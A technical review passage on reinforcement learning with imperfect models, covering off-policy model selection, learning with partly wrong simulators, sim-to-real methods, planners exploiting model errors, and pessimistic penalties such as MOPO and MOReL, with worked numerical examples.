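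The guarantee also requires a strong form of coverage, in which the probability of moving to any state, from anywhere, is at most a constant C times that state's share of the data. In a deterministic problem each transition has probability 1, so with a million reachable states C must be at least a million, and the required sample size grows with C². Xie and Jiang construct a simple problem in which the tournament fails under a weaker, more common coverage condition, although the logged data in that example has unnatural gaps.

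*Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) developed the tournament into a practical way to select policies. It takes little computation when there are few candidates, because the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of candidates and in proportion to the size of the log.

### Avoiding the squared error

In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) study a narrower task. They use data logged under one policy to choose the candidate that best predicts the value of another policy.

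The obvious score, the average squared temporal-difference error, can select the wrong candidate even with unlimited data. Suppose one candidate correctly values always staying in the original game at $10, and another values it at $5. A candidate's temporal-difference error is its value minus the sum of the observed reward and the discounted next value. For the $10 candidate, this error is −3 when the game continues and 6 when it ends, so it averages 0 but its square averages 18. For the $5 candidate, the errors are −3.5 and 1, and the square averages 8.5. Choosing the lower score therefore selects the $5 candidate. This is the double-sampling problem again. The average square includes variance from the random next state, and that variance is larger when the values are larger.

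Liu and colleagues multiply each temporal-difference error by the value that some candidate gives to the same state and action, average the products over the log, and only then take the absolute value. A candidate's score is the largest result from any multiplier. For the $10 candidate, both multipliers give 0. For the $5 candidate, the average error is −2 and the multipliers give 10 and 20, so its score is 20 and the $10 candidate is chosen. In larger problems, the multipliers prevent positive errors in some states from cancelling negative ones in others.

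This method, LSTD-Tournament, needs no rounding, and its data requirement grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴. Its guarantee depends on a different coverage condition and weakens when two candidates are almost proportional, which can happen when they come from similar settings of one algorithm.

Liu and colleagues tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 15 candidate simulators that differed in gravity or random noise. One of these served as the real environment and produced a log of 3,200 transitions. Choosing the simulator with the smallest distance between predicted and observed next states worked badly when noise was high, which is consistent with Jiang's analysis of prediction losses. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method overall. The original tournament mostly gave the same results as the squared error, perhaps because there was too little data to form useful groups.

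In a smaller test with five simulators, Liu and colleagues also tried selectors that use the candidate models to estimate Bellman residuals. LSTD-Tournament generally did better than these selectors, although it uses only the values and the researchers had expected the extra information to give the other selectors an advantage. They also found that selection is hardest when the candidates differ moderately, because very similar simulators give nearly the same answer and very different ones are easy to tell apart.

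### When no candidate is right

Most of these guarantees are simplest when one candidate is exactly correct, which rarely happens with learned models. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) replaces the multipliers with differences between candidates. The ideal multiplier for detecting a candidate's mistakes is its own error, which is approximated by the difference between that candidate and a nearly correct one.

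However, if all candidates are somewhat wrong, even the best one could score poorly when compared with a very bad rival. Van der Laan and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the two. They prove that the winner's error is at most a constant times that of the best candidate, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Near-duplicate candidates do not weaken this guarantee. The guarantee requires a condition linking the log to the policy, which always holds if the policy produced the log but can fail otherwise. A second version drops the condition by weighting the data to match the policy's occupancy, which the designer must estimate.

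The table gives the average error in the predicted value of a policy. Hopper errors are in units of reward, and DeepOPE errors are a share of the range between the best and worst policies in each environment.

| Selector | Hopper, 15 candidates | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, 5 candidates | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences with penalty | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| Same, weighted by occupancy | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
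| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

The new method clearly improves on LSTD-Tournament on Hopper, where the candidates come from simulators and usually include the correct one. DeepOPE, a benchmark with four simulated robots, is closer to practice because its 60 candidates per problem are neural networks trained on logs. The four tournament methods are practically tied there, although a guarantee for imperfect candidates ought to help most in that setting. The methods' average error is about 60% of the gap between the best and worst policies, which is too large for fine distinctions between policies. The averages alone do not show how much of this error comes from poor selection and how much from having no good candidate to select.

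*Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) reports that, with 150 learned models to choose from, policies picked by two common selection schemes could earn much less reward than the policy from the best model. It proposes using a small amount of real interaction, rather than the log alone, to choose the model.

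## Learning with a simulator that is wrong in a few places

Many agents start with a ready-made simulator instead of a log. A warehouse robot's simulator may be right about almost everything and wrong about one slippery patch of floor. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, asked how much real experience such a simulator saves if it errs at only a few state-action pairs and nobody knows which. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning near-optimal with high probability.)

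In his setting, an episode lasts H steps, each state can occur at only one time step, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The simulator has the right rewards but may have wrong transition probabilities. The analysis counts the real trajectories an algorithm uses, but not its planning in the simulator. A state-action pair is ξ-incorrect if the total variation distance between its simulated and true next-state distributions is greater than ξ. In the stay-or-quit game, this distance was 0.095 for staying in the estimated model, so staying is ξ-incorrect when ξ is 0.05 but not when ξ is 0.1.

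Jiang wanted an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the optimum. The number of real trajectories it used was allowed to depend on the number of incorrect state-action pairs, the horizon H and 1/ε, but not on the total number of states or actions.

### One wrong pair can make a simulator useless

Without further conditions, no such algorithm exists. Jiang illustrates this with a grid in which a row of obstacles with one gate separates the agent from a reward. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode. The simulator is wrong about only one state-action pair, because it shows an obstacle in place of the gate. Every plan in the simulator is therefore worth 0, so it doesn't help the agent find the gate. The agent has to try the obstacles one by one, which takes longer in a larger grid.

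The formal proof uses a multi-armed bandit, in which the agent makes one choice among many actions. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others do so with probability 1/2. The simulator uses probability 1/2 for every action, so it is wrong about one of them. With or without this simulator, finding the better action takes on the order of |A|/ε² trials, where |A| is the number of actions. For 1,000 actions and an ε of 0.1, that is about 100,000 trials, ignoring constants. If the agent makes H choices in a row and only one sequence is slightly better, the number of trials rises to the order of |A|^H/ε².

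An agent that trusts the simulator loses at most 0.1 in the bandit, but it loses the whole reward in the grid.

### Requiring the simulator to stay optimistic

A simulator can fail to help even if its optimal value is at least as high as the true one. The grid simulator does not meet this condition, because its best plan is worth nothing. Suppose it also shows a false gate where there is really an obstacle. It then meets the condition with only two wrong pairs. The agent tries the false gate, hits the obstacle and corrects the error, which leaves it with a simulator that has no gate. The agent could have invented the false gate itself by guessing a location, so the simulator has not helped.

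Jiang's condition therefore also covers partly corrected simulators. It requires that replacing the simulated transitions with the true ones, for any subset of the ξ-incorrect pairs, gives a model whose optimal value is at least the true optimal value. With five wrong pairs there are 32 subsets, including the empty one. A simulator that shows the real gate and five false ones meets the condition, because the path through the real gate stays open whichever false gates are corrected.

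A designer can't check this condition in advance without knowing the errors, but Jiang's first algorithm does not assume it. The algorithm guarantees a policy whose value is within ε of the lowest optimal value among all the partly corrected models. This puts the policy within ε of the true optimum if the condition holds, and the guarantee weakens gradually if it fails. Suppose the simulator wrongly blocks the gate to a reward of 1 but correctly shows an open path to a reward of 0.4. The partly corrected models have optimal values of 0.4 and 1, so the policy is guaranteed a value of at least 0.4 − ε. In the original grid the lowest optimal value is 0, so the guarantee is vacuous.

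### Repairing wrong transitions

The first algorithm gradually replaces the simulator's transitions with observed ones:

1. Compute the best policy in the current model, which at the start is the simulator itself.
2. Follow this policy for a batch of real trajectories. If its average return is at most 0.7ε below the model's prediction, stop and keep it.
3. Otherwise continue to follow it, recording the next state after each state-action pair. When some pair first reaches a fixed number of samples, n, replace the model's probabilities for that pair with the observed frequencies and return to step 1.

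The agent may overwrite correct pairs too. This does no harm, because n is large enough for the new estimates to be accurate.

Let |X| be the number of ξ-incorrect pairs, with ξ set to ε/(10H²). With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm meets its guarantee after a number of trajectories of order

|X|(|X| + log(1/δ))H⁴/ε³,

ignoring constants and smaller logarithms. For 5 wrong pairs, a horizon of 10 and an ε of 0.1, the leading term |X|²H⁴/ε³ is 2.5 × 10⁸.

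When the agent stops, its policy earns nearly what the model predicts. The predicted return is the optimal value of a model very close to one of the partly corrected ones, so the policy meets the guarantee. When the agent does not stop, the model overestimates the policy's return by at least 0.6ε. By an occupancy-weighted version of the simulation lemma, at most 0.5ε of this can come from small errors outside the wrong pairs that still lack n samples. The policy must therefore visit those undersampled pairs at least 0.1ε times per trajectory on average, or once in 100 trajectories when ε is 0.1. About 10n|X|/ε trajectories are then enough to collect n samples of every wrong pair.

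The number of states doesn't matter because the agent only has to estimate the average value of the next state accurately, under the optimal value functions of the partly corrected models, rather than the whole next-state distribution. There are at most 2^|X| of these functions, and by Hoeffding's inequality, n grows with the logarithm of that number. The logarithm is proportional to |X|, which adds the second factor of |X| to the bound.

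### Penalising wrong transitions

Engineers can seldom edit individual transitions in a complex physics simulator, so Jiang's second algorithm leaves the simulator unchanged. It ends a simulated episode whenever the episode reaches a state-action pair where the agent has found the simulator to be wrong. Because rewards are never negative, this amounts to assuming the lowest possible return from then on, and the planner searches for a plan that avoids the pair.

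Penalising a correct pair could block the best path, so the agent tests each pair first. Once it has n samples of a pair, it uses the current model's optimal values to compare the average value of the observed next states with the average in the simulator. It penalises the pair if the averages differ by more than 1.5ξ, where ξ is now ε/(5H). The agent works backwards from the last time step, because penalising a late pair changes the values of the states before it. It stops when a policy's average real return is at most 0.8ε below the prediction.

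This algorithm needs on the order of |X|(|X| + log(1/δ))H²/ε³ trajectories. In the same example the leading term is 2.5 × 10⁶, a hundredth of the figure for repairing the model. It needs fewer trajectories because each pair is either penalised or not, so the agent only ever plans in one of at most 2^|X| fixed models. A repaired model contains random estimates, so its values only approximate those of an exactly corrected model. To compensate, the proof requires one-step estimates that are H times as accurate, which takes H² times as many samples.

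The penalty algorithm may produce a worse policy than the repair algorithm, because the agent avoids the state-action pairs that the simulator gets wrong instead of learning where they lead. Suppose the simulator wrongly shows the agent jumping to the reward when it passes the gate. With the repair algorithm, the agent learns where the gate leads and can plan the rest of the walk, so the guaranteed value stays close to the true optimum. With the penalty algorithm, the agent treats the gate as a dead end, and the guaranteed value falls to zero.

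The trajectory counts for repairing and penalising are both high. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) quotes a rate for learning without a simulator that comes to about 1/ε² trajectories per state-action pair in Jiang's units. In the example, repairing therefore has a smaller leading term than learning without a simulator only if the problem has more than 2.5 million pairs. For penalising, the threshold is 25,000 pairs. With the constants and logarithms in Jiang's proof and a δ of 0.05, the figure for repairing exceeds 10¹³ trajectories.

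The simulator must also be extremely accurate at all other pairs, because ξ is 0.0001 for repairing and 0.002 for penalising in this example. Jiang relaxes this requirement by showing that only errors that change the average next value need to count. For example, if an action leads at random to one of two equally valuable areas, but always leads to the same one in the simulator, the pair is correct under the relaxed definition.

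### Why the agent must consult the simulator while collecting data

In both algorithms, the agent alternates between the simulator and the real environment. Jiang proves that if the agent instead collects all its data without using the simulator, no algorithm can achieve his goal, even when the simulator is optimistic enough for both methods to work.

The proof uses the bandit again. Suppose that two of the 1,000 actions give a reward with probability 1/2 + ε in the simulator, but only one of them does in the real environment. An agent that looks at the simulator first only has to compare those two. Now suppose an algorithm could pick the better one from a small dataset collected beforehand. We could build a simulator for each of the 499,500 possible pairs of actions and run the algorithm with every simulator on the same data. The truly best action would win all 999 of its comparisons.

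Jiang calculates that repeating this on about 144 independent datasets and taking majority votes would identify the best action with probability at least 2/3. The number of datasets grows only with the logarithm of |A|, and their size does not depend on |A|. With enough actions, the total would be less than the |A|/ε² trials the bandit is known to require, so the imagined algorithm cannot exist.

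This rules out only data collection that ignores the simulator completely. It is still unknown whether a few rounds of alternation would be enough, or whether a weaker condition could replace optimism. Jiang also concedes that a huge state space with only a few errors may be unrealistic. In a continuous space, even one slippery patch contains infinitely many states. Dividing the space into cells makes the number of states finite, but the number of cells typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. He expects that better analysis could reduce the bounds, perhaps by a factor of 1/ε.

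### Robots that plan around errors

*Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) extends the penalty method to robots that must reach a goal in a single attempt, without resets. Its algorithm, CMAX, assumes deterministic transitions, so one observation is enough to expose an error. Each ordinary step costs at most 1. When an outcome differs from the prediction, CMAX raises the cost of that state-action pair to |S|, the number of states, which is as much as a path through every state could cost. The planner then avoids the pair if another path leads to the goal.

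If there is always a path to the goal that avoids all known errors, the robot reaches the goal within |S|² steps. If it can also search the whole state space before each step, the limit is |S|(|X| + 1), because the plan changes only when the robot discovers another wrong pair. In large state spaces, CMAX also penalises all states within a chosen distance of a discovered error. If this distance is too small, the robot still has many errors to discover, but if it is too large, the penalties can block good paths.

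In one test, a real robot arm had to move a heavy dumbbell past an obstacle, using a model in which the object was light. The arm could not lift the dumbbell over the obstacle, so it moved it around the back of the obstacle and reached the goal in 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light block. In a simulated pushing task with obstacles missing from the model, CMAX succeeded in 80% of 20 trials. Two methods that learned corrections to the model succeeded in 15% and 50%, and a planner whose model included the obstacles succeeded in 85%.

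In a test on a 100-by-100 grid, the benefit depended on the number of errors. The robot slips on icy cells, which the model omits. RTAA* is a search method that corrects its model as it runs. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal.

| Icy cells | CMAX | RTAA* | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 78 | 3,914 |
| 40% | 231 | 219 | 1,220 |
| 80% | 2,869 | 2,185 | 996 |

Planning with the wrong model was much faster than Q-learning even with 40% ice, so the errors don't have to be very rare for the model to be useful. With 80% ice, Q-learning was faster. Correcting the model worked slightly better than avoiding its errors, but correcting it is easy only in a small grid like this one.

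CMAX also fails when every route to the goal includes a transition that the model gets wrong. Vemula and colleagues give the example of a spring-loaded door that the model treats as an ordinary one. The robot has to push against the spring to get through, and CMAX penalises every push.

### Simulators that are slightly wrong everywhere

A simulator often has small errors everywhere instead of large errors in a few places. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (Feng, Yin and Yang, 2019) assumes that the L1 error of every transition and the error of every reward are at most β. The optimal action values in the simulator and the environment then differ by at most β/(1−γ)². If an action's value in the simulator is below the best action's by more than twice this amount, the action cannot be optimal in the environment, so the agent never needs to try it there.

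With γ at 0.9 and β at 0.001, the simulator rules out any action that looks more than 0.2 worse than the best one, on a scale where values go up to 10. With β at 0.05 the margin is 10, so the simulator rules out nothing. Feng and colleagues prove that if the agent can sample any state-action pair on demand, the number of real samples it needs is proportional to the total number of remaining actions across all states. They also prove that the agent cannot avoid trying actions that look nearly optimal. This agrees with Jiang's bandit, where all actions look equally good in the simulator.

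Qu and colleagues study an agent that has a log from a similar environment, such as a simulator. They prove that, in the worst case, even subtle differences between the two environments make the log useless. With a horizon of 10 and an ε of 0.01, this can happen even if no transition differs by more than 0.0048 in total variation.

The log does help if each transition is either exactly right or wrong by at least some known amount β. The agent first explores everywhere to find the wrong pairs, then concentrates on those. Its cost is of order

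H³|X|/ε² + H²|S|²|A|/(σβ)²,

where σ is the probability with which the agent can reach even the least accessible pair. Learning from scratch costs about H³|S||A|/ε². Take 100 states, 4 actions, 5 wrong pairs, a horizon of 10 and a σβ of 0.1. For an ε of 0.01, the log reduces the cost from 4 × 10⁹ to 4.5 × 10⁸ samples. For an ε of 0.1, finding the errors would cost more than learning from scratch, so the algorithm ignores the log. This approach needs no optimism condition, but its cost depends on the number of states, which Jiang wanted to avoid.

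In *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes*, Chai, Chen and Yang (2025) describe all transitions by one large matrix acting on known features of states and actions. They measure error by the number of entries, e, that differ between the matrices for the old and new tasks, and assume that e is small. Given enough data from the old task, the total loss over N episodes of the new one is of order √(eH⁵N), ignoring logarithmic factors, however large the matrix is. If e is 5 and H is 10, the average loss per episode falls to 10% of the largest possible return after about 500,000 episodes, ignoring constants.

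This is consistent with the bandit result, where a single error meant that learning took |A|/ε² trials. The proof requires data that are informative about the whole matrix at a rate that does not fall as the matrix grows. The bandit does not meet this requirement, because trying one action gives no information about the others.

### Using a simulator to explore or to reduce noise

A simulator that is too inaccurate to supply the final policy may still show an agent how to collect useful data. For example, a robot must push a puck precisely to score, but it can learn how the puck slides from imprecise pushes. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore train a varied set of exploratory policies in the simulator. In the real world, the agent follows each policy up to some step, then acts at random, and learns action values from the results. It then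 tests the learned policy against the simulator's best policy and keeps the better one.

They construct problems in which a learner that follows the simulator's best policy, with some random actions mixed in, needs on the order of 2^H real episodes to improve on that policy. A learner that uses exploratory policies needs only a polynomial number if the simulator's total variation error is at most λ/(64dH|A|³). Here d is the number of features that describe a state-action pair, and λ, which is at most 1/d, measures how easily policies in the simulator can reach all combinations of features.

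This condition is demanding, because with d = H = 10 and 4 actions, the error must be below about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. By the simulation lemma, the simulator's own best policy would then lose at most 0.00005 out of a possible 10, so further learning could gain almost nothing. The robot experiment is better evidence that the method is useful. On a real puck-pushing task, exploratory policies led to success in all six trials, while directly transferring the simulator's policy failed in all six.

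Real data can also improve the simulator itself. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* trains a simulator together with a critic and a policy that collects data where the simulator is weak. After a million steps on each of four MuJoCo tasks, policies trained only in the learned simulator performed close to optimally in the original task. They fell substantially further short of optimal when the simulator was instead fitted by maximum likelihood to data from an agent that only sought reward.

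Another common approach, domain randomisation, trains one policy on many variants of a simulator, for example with different amounts of friction. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) reports that the known bound on the loss grows as N³ log N when all N variants are equally likely. The paper instead studies using real data first to make plausible variants more likely. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, with many real samples, a well-chosen distribution of variants matches certainty equivalence, and both achieve the best possible rate of improvement.

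Simply mixing simulated and real transitions carries the simulator's errors into the learned values. In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) use the simulator only to reduce noise. Suppose X is a noisy measurement from the real environment and Y is the corresponding measurement from the simulator. The agent can find Y's average by running the simulator many times, then subtract from X a multiple of the difference between Y and that average. This leaves the expected value of X unchanged, however biased the simulator is. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, the best multiple removes 81% of X's variance.

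To apply this to value learning, Hemo and colleagues reset the simulator to each real state in the data and repeat the real action. The simulated data come from a different mix of states, so they must also be reweighted, and the estimates are guaranteed to be unbiased only if the weights are exact. The method reduces the noise from which state-action pairs happen to be in the data, but not the noise from random real transitions, because the simulator draws its next states independently. In tests on MuJoCo robots, it matched or outperformed methods that mix real and simulated data, but MuJoCo's transitions are deterministic, so these tests had none of the noise that the method cannot reduce.

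## How planners exploit errors in their model

An imperfect model can overestimate or underestimate the value of a fixed policy. A planner compares many policies and chooses the one with the highest value in the model, so overestimates influence its choice more than underestimates do.

More planning can make a policy worse. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to a fixed log and trained policies for four simulated robots inside that model. For three of the robots, the real return could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement.

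Researchers call this problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the model predicts incorrectly and using them to achieve high returns that do not carry over to the environment. *Dream-MPC* (2026), however, reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one control task, probably because its planner plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

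### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

Suppose a planner compares policies that are each worth $10, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $1. The middle column of the table gives the average estimate for the policy it picks. For the last column, the planner can also choose a policy worth $12, whose value it estimates without error.

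| Number of $10 policies | Average estimate for the chosen one | Chance of passing over the $12 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | 2% |
| 10 | $11.54 | 21% |
| 100 | $12.51 | 90% |
| 1,000 | $13.24 | almost 100% |

Without the $12 policy, all the planner's options are equally good, so its prediction is wrong but it loses nothing. With the $12 policy available alongside 100 other policies, the same noise usually costs the planner $2. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats finding the best option and estimating its value as separate problems. Subtracting $2.51 from the winning estimate among 100 equal policies would correct the prediction on average, but it would not improve the choice. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends judging a policy by independent physical tests rather than by its return in the model alone.

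Policies evaluated in the same learned model share many of its errors, so evaluating thousands of similar policies does not give thousands of independent estimates. But a planner can also accumulate errors by favoring overestimated actions at each step. Suppose a plan has ten choices, each between two equally good actions, and each action's estimated reward has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $1. If the plan is fixed in advance, the errors partly cancel, and the total error averages zero with a standard deviation of $3.16. A planner that always picks the action with the higher estimate overestimates the total by $5.64 on average. With 100 choices, the standard deviation for the fixed plan is $10, and the planner's average overestimate is $56.

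### When two models rank policies differently

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation by the order in which models rank policies. Let J(π) be the value of policy π in the environment and J′(π) its value in the model, with the same rewards in both. The two are exploitable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

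J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

The stay-or-quit game and its estimated model are exploitable because they rank two policies in opposite orders. Always staying is worth $10 in the game but only $8.24 in the model, while quitting pays $9 in both. If quitting paid $8, staying would rank first in both, but the model would still undervalue it. The simulation lemma limits the size of such value errors, whereas exploitability depends only on how the policies are ranked.

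A model can rank two policies in the wrong order without harming the planner's choice. With the payoff for quitting still at $8, one policy quits in the first round with probability 0.55 and otherwise always stays, while another stays once and then quits. The first is worth more in the true game ($8.90 against $8.80), but the second is worth more in the model ($8.114 against $8.106). A planner free to choose any policy would still lose nothing, because it would always stay, which is the best policy in both the game and the model.

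Like an error in estimated value, ranking two policies in the wrong order does harm only if it changes the planner's choice. If the planner then picks the worse of two policies whose true values differ by one cent, it loses one cent.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses Laidlaw and colleagues' less strict definition of a related problem, which occurs when the policy that looks best does worse than a reference policy. Applied to models, this definition would not count the harmless reversal above. It would still count the original mistake if the reference policy were tossing a coin each round, because that earns $9.29 and always quitting earns $9.

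### Why reversals are almost unavoidable

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that exploitation is unavoidable on large sets of policies, with two exceptions. The first is a trivial model, in which all policies in the set have the same value. The second is a pair of equivalent models, which rank all policies in the set in the same order. In both cases, no policy can be better than another in one model and worse in the other.

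The first result covers all non-stationary policies, whose action probabilities may change from step to step. On this set, every pair of models that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable. A smaller set of policies can make two models equivalent, as in the game with the $8 payoff. If the probability of staying is the same in every round, raising it raises the value in both the game and the model, so the two are equivalent on these policies. The reversal appeared only with policies that change their behaviour after the first round.

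The main theorem extends the result to any set of stationary policies that contains some policy and all policies with slightly different action probabilities. At each policy, the value in the environment rises fastest in one direction of change in these probabilities, and the value in the model rises fastest in a possibly different direction. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. Values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the directions agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere and the models are equivalent.

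Restricting the planner to good policies does not rule out reversals. The theorem still applies to the set of all policies within some fixed amount of the optimum, however small, and to policies that are nearly but not fully deterministic. However, if every policy in a set is within a given amount of the true optimum, a reversal among them can reduce the true return by at most that amount. The theorem proves that reversals exist but does not show that they are large. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable.

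### The link to reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on an imperfect reward function but badly on the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Bhamidipaty and colleagues adapted this definition by replacing reward functions with transition models.

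Whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, a wrong reward function in the true environment could do the same. One such function sets the reward for each state-action pair to the number of times the wrongly favoured policy visits it minus the number of times the better policy does, averaged over runs and with later visits discounted. By this count, the better policy in the original game stays 2.5 times and never quits. The other policy quits once and spends 1.5 more steps in the end state than the better policy does. The reward is therefore −2.5 for staying, 1 for quitting and 1.5 for each step after the end. With this reward, always quitting is worth 14.5 and always staying is worth 5.

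The converse is false. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes action A, and another gives 1 whenever it takes action B. They rank the policies "always A" and "always B" in opposite orders. But neither policy's value depends on which states the agent visits, so no error in the transition model could reverse either ranking.

The results for finite policy sets also differ between reward functions and transition models. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies and any reward function, there is a different, non-trivial reward function that never reverses the ranking of two policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues added a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, and showed that transition models have no such guarantee. In their counterexample, one policy earns 1 at every step, another always earns 0, and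 a third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The first is best and the second worst whatever the transition probabilities are.

This counterexample rules out a model that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, but only because every model ranks these three policies correctly, so it doesn't illustrate the danger. The original game is a better example, because its wrong model reverses the order of the only two policies in the set. It is still an open question which finite sets of policies allow a model to rank them differently without reversing any pair.

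### The safe horizon

Bhamidipaty and colleagues call two models ε-exploitable if some policy is better than another by more than ε in one model and worse by more than ε in the other, which excludes tiny reversals. They then ask how long the horizon can be before a reversal larger than ε becomes possible.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the models' next-state distributions. The safe horizon is

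H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's tight bound on value error. With exact rewards and an effective horizon of h, the bound is B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ). If a reversal exceeds ε in both models, the two differences in value add up to more than 2ε. Their sum also equals the sum of two value errors, one for each policy, so it is at most 2B. Such a reversal therefore requires B > ε, and solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon.

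| Tolerance ε | Safe horizon when δ = 0.01 | Safe horizon when δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 steps | 10.6 steps |
| 1 | 11 steps | 32.6 steps |
| 10 | 37.4 steps | 105.6 steps |

A simpler rule, 1/(1−γ) < √(ε/δ), is slightly stricter. For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1 it gives 10 steps instead of 11.

For a given δ, any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one pair of models. The proof uses an example with two actions. One keeps the agent in a rewarding state, the other has probability δ of sending it to a worthless state forever, and the two models disagree about which action is which. Most pairs are less extreme. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give two three-state examples with γ at 0.9. The largest reversal was 0.66 in the first, where the theorem allowed up to 8.79, and 4.35 in the second, where it allowed up to 8.52. They compared only policies that use the same action probabilities in every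 state.

The theorem guarantees less than the name "safe horizon" suggests. Within the safe horizon, the planning loss can still reach 2ε, since each value error can be as large as ε. In the earlier case where quitting pays $8.30 and the player loses $1.70, quitting looks only 6 cents better in the model, so the reversal is too small to count at a tolerance of 10 cents.

The theorem also applies the same discount factor to both models. If the policy is evaluated at γ = 0.99, a planner that shortens its effective horizon to 11 steps also ignores later rewards, and by the 2015 bound on shallow planning it could lose up to 89 out of 100 in value. The calculation of the safe horizon does not include this loss.

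A designer may prefer to set the tolerance as a fraction of the largest possible value, h. The bound B keeps the value error within 10% of h if 1 − 1/(1 + (h−1)δ) is at most 0.1. For an L1 error of 0.02, δ is 0.01 and the effective horizon can be at most about 12 steps. Reducing the L1 error to 0.002 extends this limit to about 112 steps. The bound on planning loss is twice the bound on value error, so keeping the loss below 10% of h with an L1 error of 0.02 allows only about 6 steps.

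### Penalising uncertain predictions

An agent that learns from a fixed log cannot use the environment to test a plan that looks suspiciously good. It can plan pessimistically by lowering its estimates where it has little data.

In a problem with a single choice, the agent would pick the option with the highest lower confidence limit. Jiang and Xie show that if all the limits are valid, the agent's loss is at most the gap between the best option's true value and that option's lower limit. This is because the chosen option is worth at least its own limit, which is at least as high as the best option's limit. The bound does not depend on errors in the estimates of the other options.

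In the earlier example with 100 noisy policies, subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate reduces the chance of passing over the $12 policy from 90% to 0.3%. The penalty works because some estimates are more uncertain than others. Without the $12 policy, it would lower every estimate by $2 and leave their ranking unchanged.

Two methods from 2020 brought this idea to learned models. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every reward, so that the planner uses

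penalised reward = r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where u(s,a) is an upper limit on the model's error for action a in state s, and λ converts that error into lost value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u limits the total variation, λ is γ/(1−γ). The penalties add up to at least the value error, so no policy's penalised value exceeds its true value.

Let U(π) be the discounted sum of u that policy π collects in the model. Yu and colleagues prove that the planned policy's true value is at least J(π) − 2λU(π) for every policy π. The factor of two arises because the model may undervalue π by as much as λU(π), and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The planned policy is therefore at most slightly worse than any policy that stays where the model is accurate, including the one that produced the log if the model fits the log well. But the theoretical penalty is large at long horizons. At γ = 0.99,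 the penalty for a total variation of 0.01 is 0.99 per step, almost as large as the maximum reward.

Kidambi and colleagues' MOReL method divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. An unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, where the agent receives the lowest reward forever. This resembles Jiang's penalty for known simulator errors, except that MOReL also penalises pairs where the model may be right. With rewards between −1 and 1, an exact model of the known pairs and perfect planning, the loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times the average of γ^T, where T is the step at which the optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair. At γ = 0.99, this bound is about 73 if T is always 100 and 1.3 if T is always 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no offline method can avoid this kind of loss in the worst case.

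In their robot tests, the value in the pessimistic model followed the real return closely and never exceeded it by much. The return also improved almost steadily, without the drops that occurred when they planned in the unpenalised model.

### When the penalty is wrong

These guarantees require a valid limit on the model's error, which a neural network does not provide. Yu and colleagues use an ensemble of models and set u to the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. They concede that this has no theoretical guarantee and that λ needs tuning. Their u also includes the environment's randomness, so it can penalise a noisy transition whose probabilities the model has learned perfectly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, such methods typically base the penalty on disagreement between ensemble members, which is closer to what the theory requires. MOReL also uses disagreement,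 with a threshold that the designer has to tune.

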